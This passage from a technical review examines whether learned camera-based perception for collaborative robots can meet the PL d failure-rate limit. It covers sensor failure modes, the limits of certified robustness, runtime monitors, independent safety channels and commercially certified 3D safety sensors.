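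The bound covers only perception errors. Failures of the camera, the computer and the robot's brakes count towards the same limit of 10⁻⁶, and the bound leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ for all of them. The sets with a single factor would leave almost all of the limit for these failures. Even then, a low PFHd alone would not be enough for the single-channel system to reach PL d.

The trial with a real Franka Emika arm adds little to the statistical evidence. In every test, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but the study does not report the number of tests. The trial also used a depth camera, which makes different errors from stereo triangulation, so the failure-rate bound does not apply to the system tested with the arm.

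Speed is another open problem. The image detector for OOD inputs takes 36.39 milliseconds, more than half of the median processing time of 65.86 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the detector adds more than 9 cm to the separation distance. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so the computer must either process several images at once or skip some. If it skips images, the 50 input poses cover more than two seconds, and the calibration for 25 frames a second no longer applies. Thumm and colleagues leave guaranteed computing times and tests on a larger, more varied set of movements to future work.

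### A shorter test for gross errors

The most dangerous errors are likely to be gross ones, such as mistaking a coat on a hook for the worker. The shield would then protect the coat instead of the worker, and the arm could hit the worker at full speed. In the simulated schedule, the worker is in the robot's path 3.8 percent of the time. If every gross error during that time caused a collision, the system could make only about one gross error per 38,000 hours overall and still meet the limit for PL d.

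The existing recordings are much too short to show that a learned camera system reaches the required failure rate. Human3.6M averages about half an hour of recordings per person. If the test person's recordings include no gross error, they show with 95 percent confidence only that such errors occur less than about six times an hour.

A direct test for gross errors would be much shorter than one for collisions, because every gross error would count, wherever the worker was standing. Showing that they occur less than once in 38,000 hours would take about 115,000 hours without a gross error, or seven weeks for 100 robots running day and night. Bermuth and colleagues suggest running their system in real factories where other sensors already protect the workers, so nobody would have to depend on the cameras during the test. The developers would still need to measure each worker's position independently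 to detect the errors. The result would apply only to the tested version of the network and to similar workplaces.

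## Do certificates cover the ways sensors really fail?

Most certificates cover changes that are easy to write as formulas, but sensors fail for physical reasons. A camera system can run for months without gross errors and then start making them because dust has settled on the lens or somebody has hung a new lamp over the bench. Failure rates from working robots are scarce, and nobody seems to have published how often lenses get too dirty to use, how often cameras freeze or how fast sensor clocks drift apart. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers cause a failure on purpose and measure its effect.

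### Darkness, blur, dirt and reflective clothing

Ordinary cameras work poorly in darkness, backlight, fog and sudden changes in light, according to *Kamera, Lidar oder Radar* (2026), an overview of robot sensors for German engineers. Laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras, which time the return of their own infrared light, can work in the dark, but other depth cameras may not. In a test for *RadPose* (2026), a system that estimates body poses from radio waves, a depth camera in a poorly lit room produced no skeleton, while the radio system did. Nobody could check how accurate the radio poses were, because the camera normally supplied the reference positions.

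Simulated darkness does much less damage. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) lowered the brightness of recorded images, and its network's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, to 83.58 percent. But darkening a good image leaves out the noise and motion blur that a real camera adds in a dark room, where it keeps its shutter open for longer. During a 20-millisecond exposure, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels 4 cm. If the hand is one metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, it blurs across 24 pixels.

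*From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of traffic signs, cites benchmarks in which networks trained only on clean images lost more than half their accuracy under natural disturbances. Dirt on the lens is a further problem because it stays in the same place. A worker's hand resting behind a smear is missing from every frame, so waiting for more frames doesn't help.

Clothing can affect whether a car brakes for a pedestrian. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road, varying its clothes and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 percent of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent and the Subaru Forester in 2 percent. With low beams and no street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 30 percent when the mannequin wore black. When the researchers added reflective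 strips like those many factory workers wear, neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed down. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the sensors were inadequate or that the detection software handles unusual appearances badly.

A fruit-picking robot described in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) uses the same material. Its software detects the strong lidar reflections from high-visibility vests. Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a beam is certain to hit a reflective strip only while the strip is wide enough to span the gap between neighbouring beams. The study used this geometry to calculate a guaranteed detection range of 3.6 m. In 863 recorded sightings at 1 to 8 m, detection closely matched the calculation and became less reliable beyond 3.6 m. The guarantee doesn't depend on a neural network, but it requires the worker to wear the vest and face the lidar with nothing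 in the way.

### The right picture at the wrong time

A certificate for changes to the image does not cover faults that leave every pixel correct. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last image, for example, the detector keeps placing the worker where they used to be. After half a second, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s can be a metre from that position.

Clock errors are similar. Suppose two cameras 12 cm apart watch a hand two metres away, again with a focal length of 600 pixels. The hand's position differs by 36 pixels between the two images, and the software calculates its distance from that difference. If one camera takes its picture 20 milliseconds late, a hand moving sideways at 2.0 m/s shifts by 4 cm, or 12 pixels. Depending on the direction, the software then places the hand at 3 m or 1.5 m. Many stereo cameras avoid this by triggering both lenses with one signal, but separate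 cameras, or a camera and a lidar, need synchronised clocks.

Calibration errors also grow when they affect only one lens. If a knock or temperature change turns one of the two cameras by 0.1 degrees, its picture shifts by about one pixel, which changes the calculated distance to a worker three metres away by about 14 cm. The earlier separation-distance example allowed only 10 cm for all uncertainty about the person's position.

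### Surfaces that return no depth, or the wrong one

Depth sensors fail on many everyday materials. Dark cloth may reflect too little light to measure. With a transparent object, the sensor may return no reading or measure the distance to whatever is behind it, as *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains. In experiments for *StereoPolicy* (2026), a glass cup partly or completely disappeared from the depth data as a robot lifted it. The study's method works directly from stereo images, but it succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts to hang the cup on a rack. A robot near people could similarly miss a pane of glass that a worker is carrying.

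*MAROON* (2024) compared four kinds of sensor on the same objects at close range. An infrared time-of-flight sensor measured see-through objects and thin structures inaccurately, and shiny metal could overload it. When it faced a mirror, it measured the distance to the first matt object in the reflection. Stereo cameras had the most trouble with surfaces without visible texture, such as a sponge. Radio sensing was least accurate on materials such as foam, fabric and thin plastic, because much of the signal does not bounce straight back. Radio sensors work well in the dark, but they may be worse at measuring a loose jacket.

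Sunlight or light from another sensor can also spoil the measurements of structured-light cameras, which project a pattern and calculate depth from its distortion. According to the survey *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2025), the main problem for time-of-flight sensors is light that bounces off several surfaces before it returns. A detour that adds 40 cm to the light's path can make a hand appear up to 20 cm too far away. This is dangerous if the robot is on the same side of the hand as the sensor, because the hand is then closer to the robot than it appears.

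Researchers disagree about what to do with missing depth. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) shows large holes in the depth data from structured-light and stereo cameras facing glass walls, windows and mirrors, and presents a network that fills them with plausible values. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), a study of mobile robots on reflective floors, warns that a wrong surface can be more hazardous than a measurement marked as unreliable. Near people, marking the gap is safer. The software can treat a marked gap as a possible person and slow the arm, but it has no reason to slow the arm if the network has filled in an empty bench where a worker's sleeve is.

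### When part of the person is hidden

Hiding part of the body lowers accuracy far more than darkening the picture does. In the industrial study that tested artificial darkness, covering the face lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Covering the upper body lowered it to 43.17 percent, and covering the whole body lowered it to 30.00 percent.

People's bodies often block a camera's view of their own limbs, especially at close range. *Real-Time Arm Posture Estimation for Robot-Aided Physiotherapy via RGB-D--Robot Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes a therapy robot that moves a patient's arm while a depth camera watches. The camera sometimes lost track of the arm, mainly because the patient's own body blocked the view. The robot could still estimate the arm's posture from its own joint positions, and adding the camera reduced the median error by another 27 percent. A robot at a workbench can't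 fall back on its joint positions in this way because it isn't holding the worker's arm.

Pose networks can also fail when a person is too close. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) used a simulated humanoid that had to touch a partner in particular places. When the robot relied on a separate pose network, HMR2.0, to locate the partner, recall of the intended contacts was between 1.3 and 8.2 percent, even with a tolerance of 30 cm. The controller may be partly responsible, but the paper attributes the failure to pose estimation at contact range, where a collaborative robot most needs to know the position of a hand.

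### Twenty-two disturbances, seven robots

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these failures under the same conditions. It tested seven robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The policies did simulated household tasks, with no people present, under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the policies completed at the mildest and strongest settings.

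| Disturbance | Mildest and strongest setting | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.0 | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| Sensor noise | Standard deviation 0.01; 0.05 | 74.0; 70.0 | 64.5; 56.0 | 65.5; 66.0 |
| Brighter or darker light | 10%; 75% | 74.0; 74.5 | 68.5; 65.0 | 62.5; 66.5 |
| Motion blur | 5 pixels; 15 pixels | 65.0; 0.5 | 56.0; 2.0 | 65.5; 64.5 |
| Liquid splashed on the image | 5%; 36% of the area | 70.5; 53.5 | 52.0; 26.0 | 63.5; 49.5 |
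| Part of the image covered | 10%; 40% | 62.0; 21.5 | 41.5; 7.5 | 52.0; 19.0 |
| Camera moved | Up to 5° and 1 cm; 15° and 5 cm | 68.5; 31.5 | 58.5; 29.5 | 66.5; 49.5 |
| Robot's joint and gripper data missing | 10%, last value held; 100%, set to zero | 69.5; 70.5 | 61.0; 6.5 | 68.0; 0.5 |
| Commands delayed | 1 step; 5 steps | 72.5; 35.0 | 59.0; 14.5 | 65.0; 42.5 |

The drop from the undisturbed score to the mildest setting is suspiciously large. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent with JPEG compression at quality 90, which most people would not notice. The same policy also succeeded more often with five irrelevant objects in the scene (93.0 percent) than with one (75.5 percent). Something besides the disturbances probably lowered the scores in the disturbed runs, and Chen and colleagues do not explain it. The change from the mildest to the strongest setting is therefore more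 informative.

By that measure, noise and lighting make little difference to these three policies. Strong motion blur almost completely disables two of them and hardly affects the third, so a developer can't assume that one network will tolerate a disturbance because another does. Covering part of the image harms every policy. Across all three strengths, the seven policies kept an average of 32.7 percent of their undisturbed success, the worst result for any disturbance.

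Task completion does not measure human safety, since a robot that fails its task may simply stand still. The experiment also applies one disturbance at a time, while dusk in a factory can bring darkness, blur and glare together. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) list certified robustness over a whole sequence of movements as an open problem for policies of this kind.

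### How large these changes are

In the earlier example of randomized smoothing, the certified radius was 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a change affects all of them equally, a radius of 1.16 allows

1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003

per value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness levels. The table compares this with some realistic changes. The last column gives their l-infinity size in brightness levels.

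| Change | l2 size | Largest change to any value |
|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by one level | 1.5 | 1 level |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 | 255 levels |
| Sensor noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 3.9 | About 12 levels |
| A hand of 10 by 10 pixels blends into the bench (change of 0.3) | 5.2 | 77 levels |
| A smudge shifts 1% of the pixels by 0.3 | 11.6 | 77 levels |
| The light dims by 10% over a mid-grey scene | 19.4 | 13 levels |

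Even a single white pixel lies outside the radius, and the smudge is ten times the size of the radius. To cover the smudge with the same 99 percent share of correct answers, a developer would need smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 5. That is five times the range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything through that much noise.

A larger l2 radius would not solve the problem. Dimming the light by 10 percent changes the image almost four times as much in l2 norm as removing the hand does. A radius large enough to cover the dimming would therefore also cover the image without the hand, and the detector would have to report a hand that is not visible. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out more generally that common disturbances leave the correct answer unchanged even when their norm is large, and that such norms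 are a poor measure of how different two images look.

The l-infinity norm suits lighting changes better. Under this norm, the dimming measures 13 levels and the vanished hand 77, so a certificate could cover the dimming without also covering the vanished hand. But the work on full-size object detectors described earlier allowed changes of only 1 or 2 levels, and even then it relied on sampling.

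### Which certificate covers which failure

The next table shows whether each of four kinds of guarantee covers each failure. A norm ball contains every change up to a given size. A geometric set contains the images that a modelled physical change, such as a camera turning, can produce. The column "few elements" refers to certificates like those of Wang and colleagues, which let a limited number of pixels or depth readings change by any amount. "If recorded" means that a conformal prediction set accounts for the failure only if the calibration data include it.

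| Failure | Effect on the data | Norm ball | Geometric set | Few elements | Conformal set | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | A fixed patch is dark or blurred | Only if very faint | No | Only specks | If recorded | A model of dirt, and data on how it builds up |
| Glare | Part of the image turns white; depth readings vanish | No | No | No | If recorded | A model of overloaded sensors |
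| Darkness | Less contrast, more noise | Only slight dimming | Partly, as a brightness change | No | If recorded | Noise and dimming in one certificate |
| Motion blur | Edges spread out | No | Yes, if the whole image blurs evenly | No | If recorded | Blur of a moving hand alone |
| Frozen or dropped frames | The picture is correct but old | No | No | No | If recorded | A limit on the age of the data |
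| Clock drift | Each reading is correct, but they don't match | No | Possibly, as a movement of the person | No | Not if it grows later | A limit on the time difference |
| Calibration drift | Calculated positions shift | No | Yes, for a turning camera | No | Not if it grows later | Proofs that include the calculation of depth |
| Dark, shiny or transparent surfaces | Depth is missing or belongs to another surface | No | No | Only a few dozen readings | If recorded | A model of the material |
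| Interference between sensors | False depth over an area | No | No | Only a few readings | If recorded | Tests with all sensors running |
| Hidden person or unusual posture | Part of the person is absent or looks unfamiliar | No | Only for modelled objects and movements | No | If recorded, and only on average | Enough recordings of rare cases |

No formula-based certificate covers more than a few of these failures. The conformal column shows more of them covered, but the conformal guarantee is an average over all frames. Prediction sets with 99 percent coverage can still miss the worker in every frame with glare if glare affects less than 1 percent of frames.

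Geometric sets look most promising for faults in how a camera is mounted, because a few numbers describe those faults completely. Covering dirt or glare would first require describing every shape a smear or reflection can take.

### How certified networks cope with fog and poor light

Even if no certificate covers fog, networks built for certification might cope with it better than others. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested smoothed classifiers on 15 common corruptions at five strengths. They measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero whenever the answer was wrong. For clean ImageNet photographs it was 0.600, and for corrupted ones it was 0.256. The result depended heavily on the type of corruption:

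- 0.385 for noise, pixelation and JPEG compression
- 0.228 for blur and distortion
- 0.155 for fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast

On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a radius of 0.155 allows a change of about a tenth of a brightness level in each pixel value. The theorem still holds for a foggy image, so further changes within the radius can't alter the answer, but the fog may already have made that answer wrong.

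Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the noise used in training. Random noise mostly adds fine detail, so the network learns to tolerate changes at that scale. Fog and dim light instead change the broad areas of light and dark. The researchers therefore trained networks on images with patterns altered at every scale, and added a penalty for differing outputs on altered versions of the same image. The average radius on corrupted photographs rose from 0.256 to 0.399. Most of the improvement apparently came from the penalty, since a network trained with noise and a similar penalty reached 0.395.

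Training a network to be easier to verify (certified training) has more mixed effects. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared several versions of it on images of handwritten digits with 15 corruptions not seen in training. Certified training beat standard training on every corruption except brightness, where it failed badly and adversarial training also failed. It helped a great deal when only the edges of the digits remained, but adversarial training did better when stripes were added. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not necessarily the best on corrupted images.

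The failure on brightness is worrying for a factory, where the light changes all day. It may happen because a network can learn to ignore small changes by treating everything below a certain brightness as black, and brightening the whole picture raises the background above that level. But recognizing digits is much simpler than estimating body pose, so a body-pose network might behave differently.

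*CTBENCH* also shows why using several certified networks would not necessarily make up for the failures of each one. When six networks were tested against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, 452 of 10,000 digit images had no certificate from any of them. There would have been almost none if the networks had failed independently, so some images seem to be hard for all six.

Certified scores also vary by chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained the same networks from different random starting points, and the scores varied by more than many published improvements. For pictures of frost on Mars, a network that did unusually well on one test set often lost its advantage on another. A developer who retrains a certified detector therefore has to verify it again and can't expect a similar result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust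 Teachers* (2026), which improves certified training, acknowledges that a high certified score does not generally ensure robustness to other disturbances or to very different data.

One method does certify changes in colour and brightness directly. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, randomly change the colours of each image before a classifier sees it. Each colour channel is multiplied by 2 to the power of a random number with standard deviation σ. If the colours of all future images shift by an average of ε on the same scale, the accuracy can fall by at most

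erf( ε / (2√2 × σ) )

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. If ε is a quarter of σ, the limit is about 10 percentage points. In pixel terms such a shift would be far outside any certified radius.

The guarantee is for average accuracy, so it doesn't apply to any particular image. It is also weak for rare failures. In one earlier calculation for performance level d, a detector could miss a person in one frame in 1,500. To guarantee that a colour shift adds no more misses than that, the average shift, ε, would have to be less than about σ/600. With σ = 1, the certificate would cover an average change of only about 0.1 percent in a colour channel. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on small photographs in ten categories.

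### Training for the loss of a whole sensor

A robot with several sensors may lose one completely, and training can prepare a network for this even without a certificate. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a force on a robot arm comes from a load or a person pushing the arm. The classifier combines the last quarter-second of force measurements with a point cloud of the scene, and it was right 97.4 percent of the time in simulation.

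The researchers then replaced one of the two inputs with random noise. They compared a network that always had both inputs during training with one trained using modality dropout, which sometimes replaces part of the inputs with noise.

| Input replaced by noise | Accuracy without modality dropout | Accuracy with modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 43.10% | 95.40% |
| Point cloud | 38.53% | 90.10% |

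A score of 38.53 percent is almost exactly what a classifier would get by calling every case a push, because 1,155 of the 3,000 cases in the simulated test set were pushes. If the classifier did this, its errors were the safer kind, because the arm gives way when it detects a push.

Modality dropout works for this kind of failure, but both training and testing used random noise. A frozen point cloud is more misleading because it shows a believable arm with nobody near it. The experiment does not show whether the network would ignore such an input.

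Moving from simulation to a real arm reduced accuracy as much as losing a sensor did. The network trained only in simulation was 38.14 percent accurate on the real robot, which Jaszczuk and colleagues attribute to sensor noise that the simulation lacked. After further training that included less than seven minutes of real recordings, accuracy rose to 91.89 percent in an hour of tests with three people.

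### What small-perturbation certificates are good for

Certificates for tiny input changes can rule out failures that tests would almost certainly miss. Suppose the inputs that make the perception system miss the worker fill one billionth of the perturbation set. A million random tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, but a sound verifier can't prove the property while such an input exists. Such an input can also recur without an attacker, because a particular lamp or compression setting may change the pixels the same way every time.

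There is also some evidence that robustness to small changes helps with larger ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that robustness to small changes, when properly tested, can be a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions. The digit experiments in *CTBENCH* support this for most of the corruptions, but not for brightness.

Certificates are most clearly useful for ordinary sensor noise, which engineers can measure. Suppose calibration shows that the noise in each of the 150,528 values follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, a little more than one brightness level. The probability that any value in an image is wrong by more than 8 levels is then about 1 in 19,000, so a proof that allows errors of up to 8 levels per value covers the noise in nearly every copy of the recorded image. If the proof allowed 11 levels, the probability of a larger error would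 be less than 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, the strictest limit per frame that the earlier calculation gave for performance level d. Real sensors also have occasional faulty pixels that don't follow a bell curve, and the developer would have to handle them separately.

Training a network to allow proofs for changes of that size lowers its accuracy. On small photographs in ten categories, a network trained in *CTBENCH* to withstand changes of 8 levels recognised 54.28 percent of unaltered images, compared with 91.27 percent after standard training, and its answers were both correct and certified for only 35.41 percent. For 2 levels, the best certified result was 64.41 percent, and that network recognised 78.82 percent of unaltered images. Reducing the noise with brighter light or a better camera may therefore help a developer more than using a stronger verifier.

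## What can monitors and independent sensors add?

Almost no certificate covers dirt, glare or frozen images, so a robot needs other protection against them. It can detect the problem and stop, or rely on a second sensor that the problem doesn't affect. A runtime monitor is software that watches a running system and can intervene.

A monitor's decision to stop is easier to prove correct than the sensor readings behind it. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for collaborative robots written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The monitor uses distance, speed, contact force and emergency signals to assign one of four risk levels, then chooses the mildest action allowed at that level, from carrying on to an emergency stop. The proofs show that the robot never carries on unchanged once the risk is above "safe", but they do not cover how the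 monitor gets its readings. If a camera places a worker three metres away when they are half a metre away, the proofs will still hold, but the monitor will let the arm carry on.

### Testing the camera

Some monitors check only the sensor. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes one for surveillance cameras. The monitor compares the brightness and fine texture of each image with an average of recent clean images. In the paper's main tests, it reported a covered lens if texture fell below 45 percent of its usual value and brightness changed by 20 to 45 levels out of 255. It doesn't add images to the average during an alarm, so a lens that stays covered can't shift the average.

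The check works only for the faults it was designed to find. On public surveillance recordings, it caught 66.7 percent of the cases where a covered lens met its stated conditions and 1.6 percent of those where it didn't. When the researchers rotated or shifted the picture, it raised an alarm in only 3 of 80 test sequences. A cruder comparison of whole images caught 77 of the 80, but it also raised alarms in 31.3 percent of undisturbed sequences. Ma and colleagues' monitor gave no false alarms in 9.09 hours of recordings without tampering, but with so short a test, the true rate could be as high as one every three hours, at 95 percent confidence.

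This check would probably miss dust that settles over weeks, because the recent images used for comparison get dusty too. It would probably also miss a frozen camera, because the image's brightness and texture stay the same. A time stamp can reveal a frozen image if the camera applies it when taking the picture and doesn't put a new stamp on an old picture.

To rely on a self-test, a developer has to prove that every fault that could hide a worker changes the measured quantity enough, and early enough. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026), a study of driver-assistance cameras, compared a camera-health score with an object detector's accuracy. Under motion blur the two fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, and the warning came before the detector failed. For an out-of-focus lens the correlation was −0.91, because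 accuracy did not fall steadily as the blur increased. A robot that used this score to decide when to stop would sometimes stop while its detector was still working.

### Watching the network

Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how unusual an input is rather than detecting particular faults. The scores used by Thumm and colleagues easily separated tigers from people but removed hardly any of the failed forecasts. A guarantee would require proof that every image in which the network misses a worker scores above the alarm threshold. Nobody can define that set of images, so developers can only test the score on failures they already know about.

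A monitor may be less reliable on kinds of failure that were not in its training data. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts how well an object detector will perform on a degraded image. When the researchers left one type of distortion, glass blur, out of the monitor's training, its average error on images with that distortion rose from 0.040 to 0.094. This was worse than the error of 0.056 from assuming average performance.

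A monitor that uses the robot's own camera can fail along with the detector. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested a monitor that recognises when a robot's task is going wrong. On clear images, the monitor had a 0.94 probability of scoring a failed attempt higher than a successful one. With moderate blur this fell to 0.46, which is no better than guessing, although the test included only 20 attempts. However, the blurred images scored as more novel, which could serve as a warning.

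Other monitors check whether the detector's outputs are consistent over time. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a rule requiring the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. They tested it in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In one scene, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area.

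The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenes, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3.6 percent per scene at 95 percent confidence. Its miss rate is less certain and could be as high as 21 percent. Even at the measured miss rate, the monitor would make unnoticed failures only about 15 times rarer, while ordinary detectors fall short of the PL d target by many orders of magnitude.

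In both of the missed cases, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that forbids labelling a pedestrian as a statue. But applying it requires knowing which objects really are pedestrians, and that information is available in a simulator but not in a factory. For the same reason, the monitor can't flag a worker whom the detector never found.

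A monitor must also raise its alarm early enough for the robot to stop. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends judging monitors by their warning time and the drawbacks of intervening, as well as by missed failures and false alarms. *RoboMonitor* (2026) caught 15 of 18 failures on a real robot packing reels, with no false triggers in 40 trials. It detects failed tasks, not people the robot has failed to see, and each check takes 180 to 200 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, waiting 200 milliseconds would add 52 cm to the required separation distance.

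### Making the complex system show its evidence

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a conventional monitor with its own simple perception must trade false alarms against missed obstacles. A lidar monitor that brakes whenever a small share of its points are close will brake for snowflakes, while one with a higher threshold may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell the two apart is usually too complicated to verify.

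Their solution is to let the complex software find the evidence and a small trusted program check it. Before the car continues, the main controller filters out the snow and sends the checker the remaining lidar points. Jackson and colleagues call this bundle of evidence a certificate, although it is a set of sensor readings and not a proof about a model. The checker allows the car to continue only if

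- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points extend to all the edges of the path ahead;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If a laser beam reaches a distant point, nothing blocked it on the way. Any obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the gaps between beams would have blocked at least one of them. The researchers proved by hand that the code makes these checks correctly, and used an automated solver to confirm the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points.

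The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. In tests with a model car, the checker let the car continue through falling confetti, which stood in for snow. The researchers then made the controller wrongly discard the points on some thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, so the checker did not let the car continue.

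At the bench, this design would handle missing data well. If a dark sleeve returned no laser light, an ordinary detector might report an empty bench, but the checker would find a gap and stop the arm. The sensor's measurements must still be accurate, because a mirror that makes the measured distance too long would create false evidence that the space is empty. The checker also can't distinguish a worker from an engine block. Any object that normally stands in the protected space would leave a gap, so the developer would have to account for each one in advance.

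Detecting small body parts requires many lidar points. Covering a two-metre square with points 3 cm apart takes about 4,600 points, and a finger could still fit between them. The sensor also has to sign the points so that a faulty controller can't invent them. Jackson and colleagues did not include signing in the lidar experiment, but the fastest method they timed took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and check 100 points. At that speed, signing and checking 4,600 points would take 64 milliseconds, which would add 17 cm to the separation distance.

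### A simple detector that can overrule the learned one

A safety layer can also do its own detection if a simple algorithm is good enough. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, established what a conventional lidar algorithm is certain to find. An obstacle at distance x will be detected if its height is at least

kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. *Perception Simplex* (2022) put this algorithm beneath the learned software of a simulated car. The learned software drives, and the safety layer brakes if the learned software misses an obstacle that the car might hit.

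The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. A worker may walk towards the robot, so a developer would have to add the distance the worker could cover. A hand resting on the bench might also be too low for guaranteed detection.

The safety layer in *Perception Simplex* can only bring the car to a full stop, and it treats its whole field of view as the danger zone. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) reduce needless braking by letting the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. They prove that the car still avoids obstacles that the learned detector misses, as long as the lane information is correct and does not depend on that detector. The guarantee is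 lost if the lane detection shares a processing step with the learned detector, because one fault could then mislead both layers.

This definition of independence is fairly weak because it requires only that neither function feeds into the other. Lane and obstacle detection may therefore use the same camera, and glare could make both fail at once. The guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### When two channels miss the same person

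Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one person in 1,000, and the robot stops if either of them detects somebody. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If 10 percent of each system's misses have a cause that affects both, the probability of a joint miss is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse, and shared causes account for more than 99 percent of it. Improving either channel barely helps unless the improvement also removes shared causes. Meanwhile, false alarms from the two channels add up. If each gives one an hour at different times, the robot stops needlessly twice an hour.

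Two independent channels that each miss one frame in 100,000 would meet the limit calculated earlier for PL d, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ misses per frame. But shared causes could account for no more than about one in 50,000 of each channel's misses. To show this at 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about 158,000 misses from one channel, none of them shared by the other. Collecting that many would take about 20 years of video at 25 frames a second, with somebody always in view.

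Developers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design itself.

| Shared cause | How it defeats both channels | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | An engine block hides the worker's hand from a camera and a lidar mounted side by side | Sensors on different sides of the bench |
| Common training data | Neither network has seen a kneeling worker | A channel that doesn't rely on training |
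| One clock | A clock error makes old readings from both sensors look current | Separate clocks and a limit on the age of readings |
| One mount | A knock turns both sensors by the same angle | Separate mounts, and a fixed marker in view |

A cross-check between sensors can reveal a fault only if their readings disagree. If a shared mount is knocked, both sensors may place the worker in the same wrong position. The developer also has to set a tolerance, because two working sensors never agree exactly. If the tolerance is 20 cm, either sensor can be wrong by almost that much without an alarm, and the separation distance has to allow for that error.

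Using several detectors helps when they make different mistakes, as the three pose detectors that Bermuth and colleagues combined did. The robot benefits only if it keeps away from every position the detectors estimate.

### Designs in use in 2026

Some manufacturers now sell approved three-dimensional sensors that can protect people without a learned detector. The Norwegian company Sonair makes ADAR One, which uses ultrasonic echoes to locate people and objects across a 180-by-180-degree field. According to a company press release in All About Industries, the sensor is rated PL d, its probability of dangerous failure is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the inspection body exida assessed it and issued a type-examination certificate. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* gives only a looser bound on the failure probability, below one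 in a million per hour, which is the upper limit for PL d. Sonair describes the sensor as a safety layer beneath any camera or AI software.

The American company Sensory Robotics uses time-of-flight sensors to monitor a zone around an existing industrial robot. Its SR-1 system slows the robot as someone approaches and stops it if a person or object gets too close. The company states that the system meets PL d with category 3 and has a PFHd of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, in a press release reprinted by Vision Systems Design as *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026).

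Both figures are less than a fifth of the limit for PL d, which leaves room for failures elsewhere in the safety function. However, PFHd doesn't measure how often a working sensor misses a person. Ultrasound works in darkness and glare and can detect glass, but soft clothing may reflect it weakly. Time-of-flight sensors have more trouble than ultrasound with glass and dark cloth. A camera has different weaknesses from both, so combining it with either sensor should leave fewer shared causes of failure than adding a second camera.

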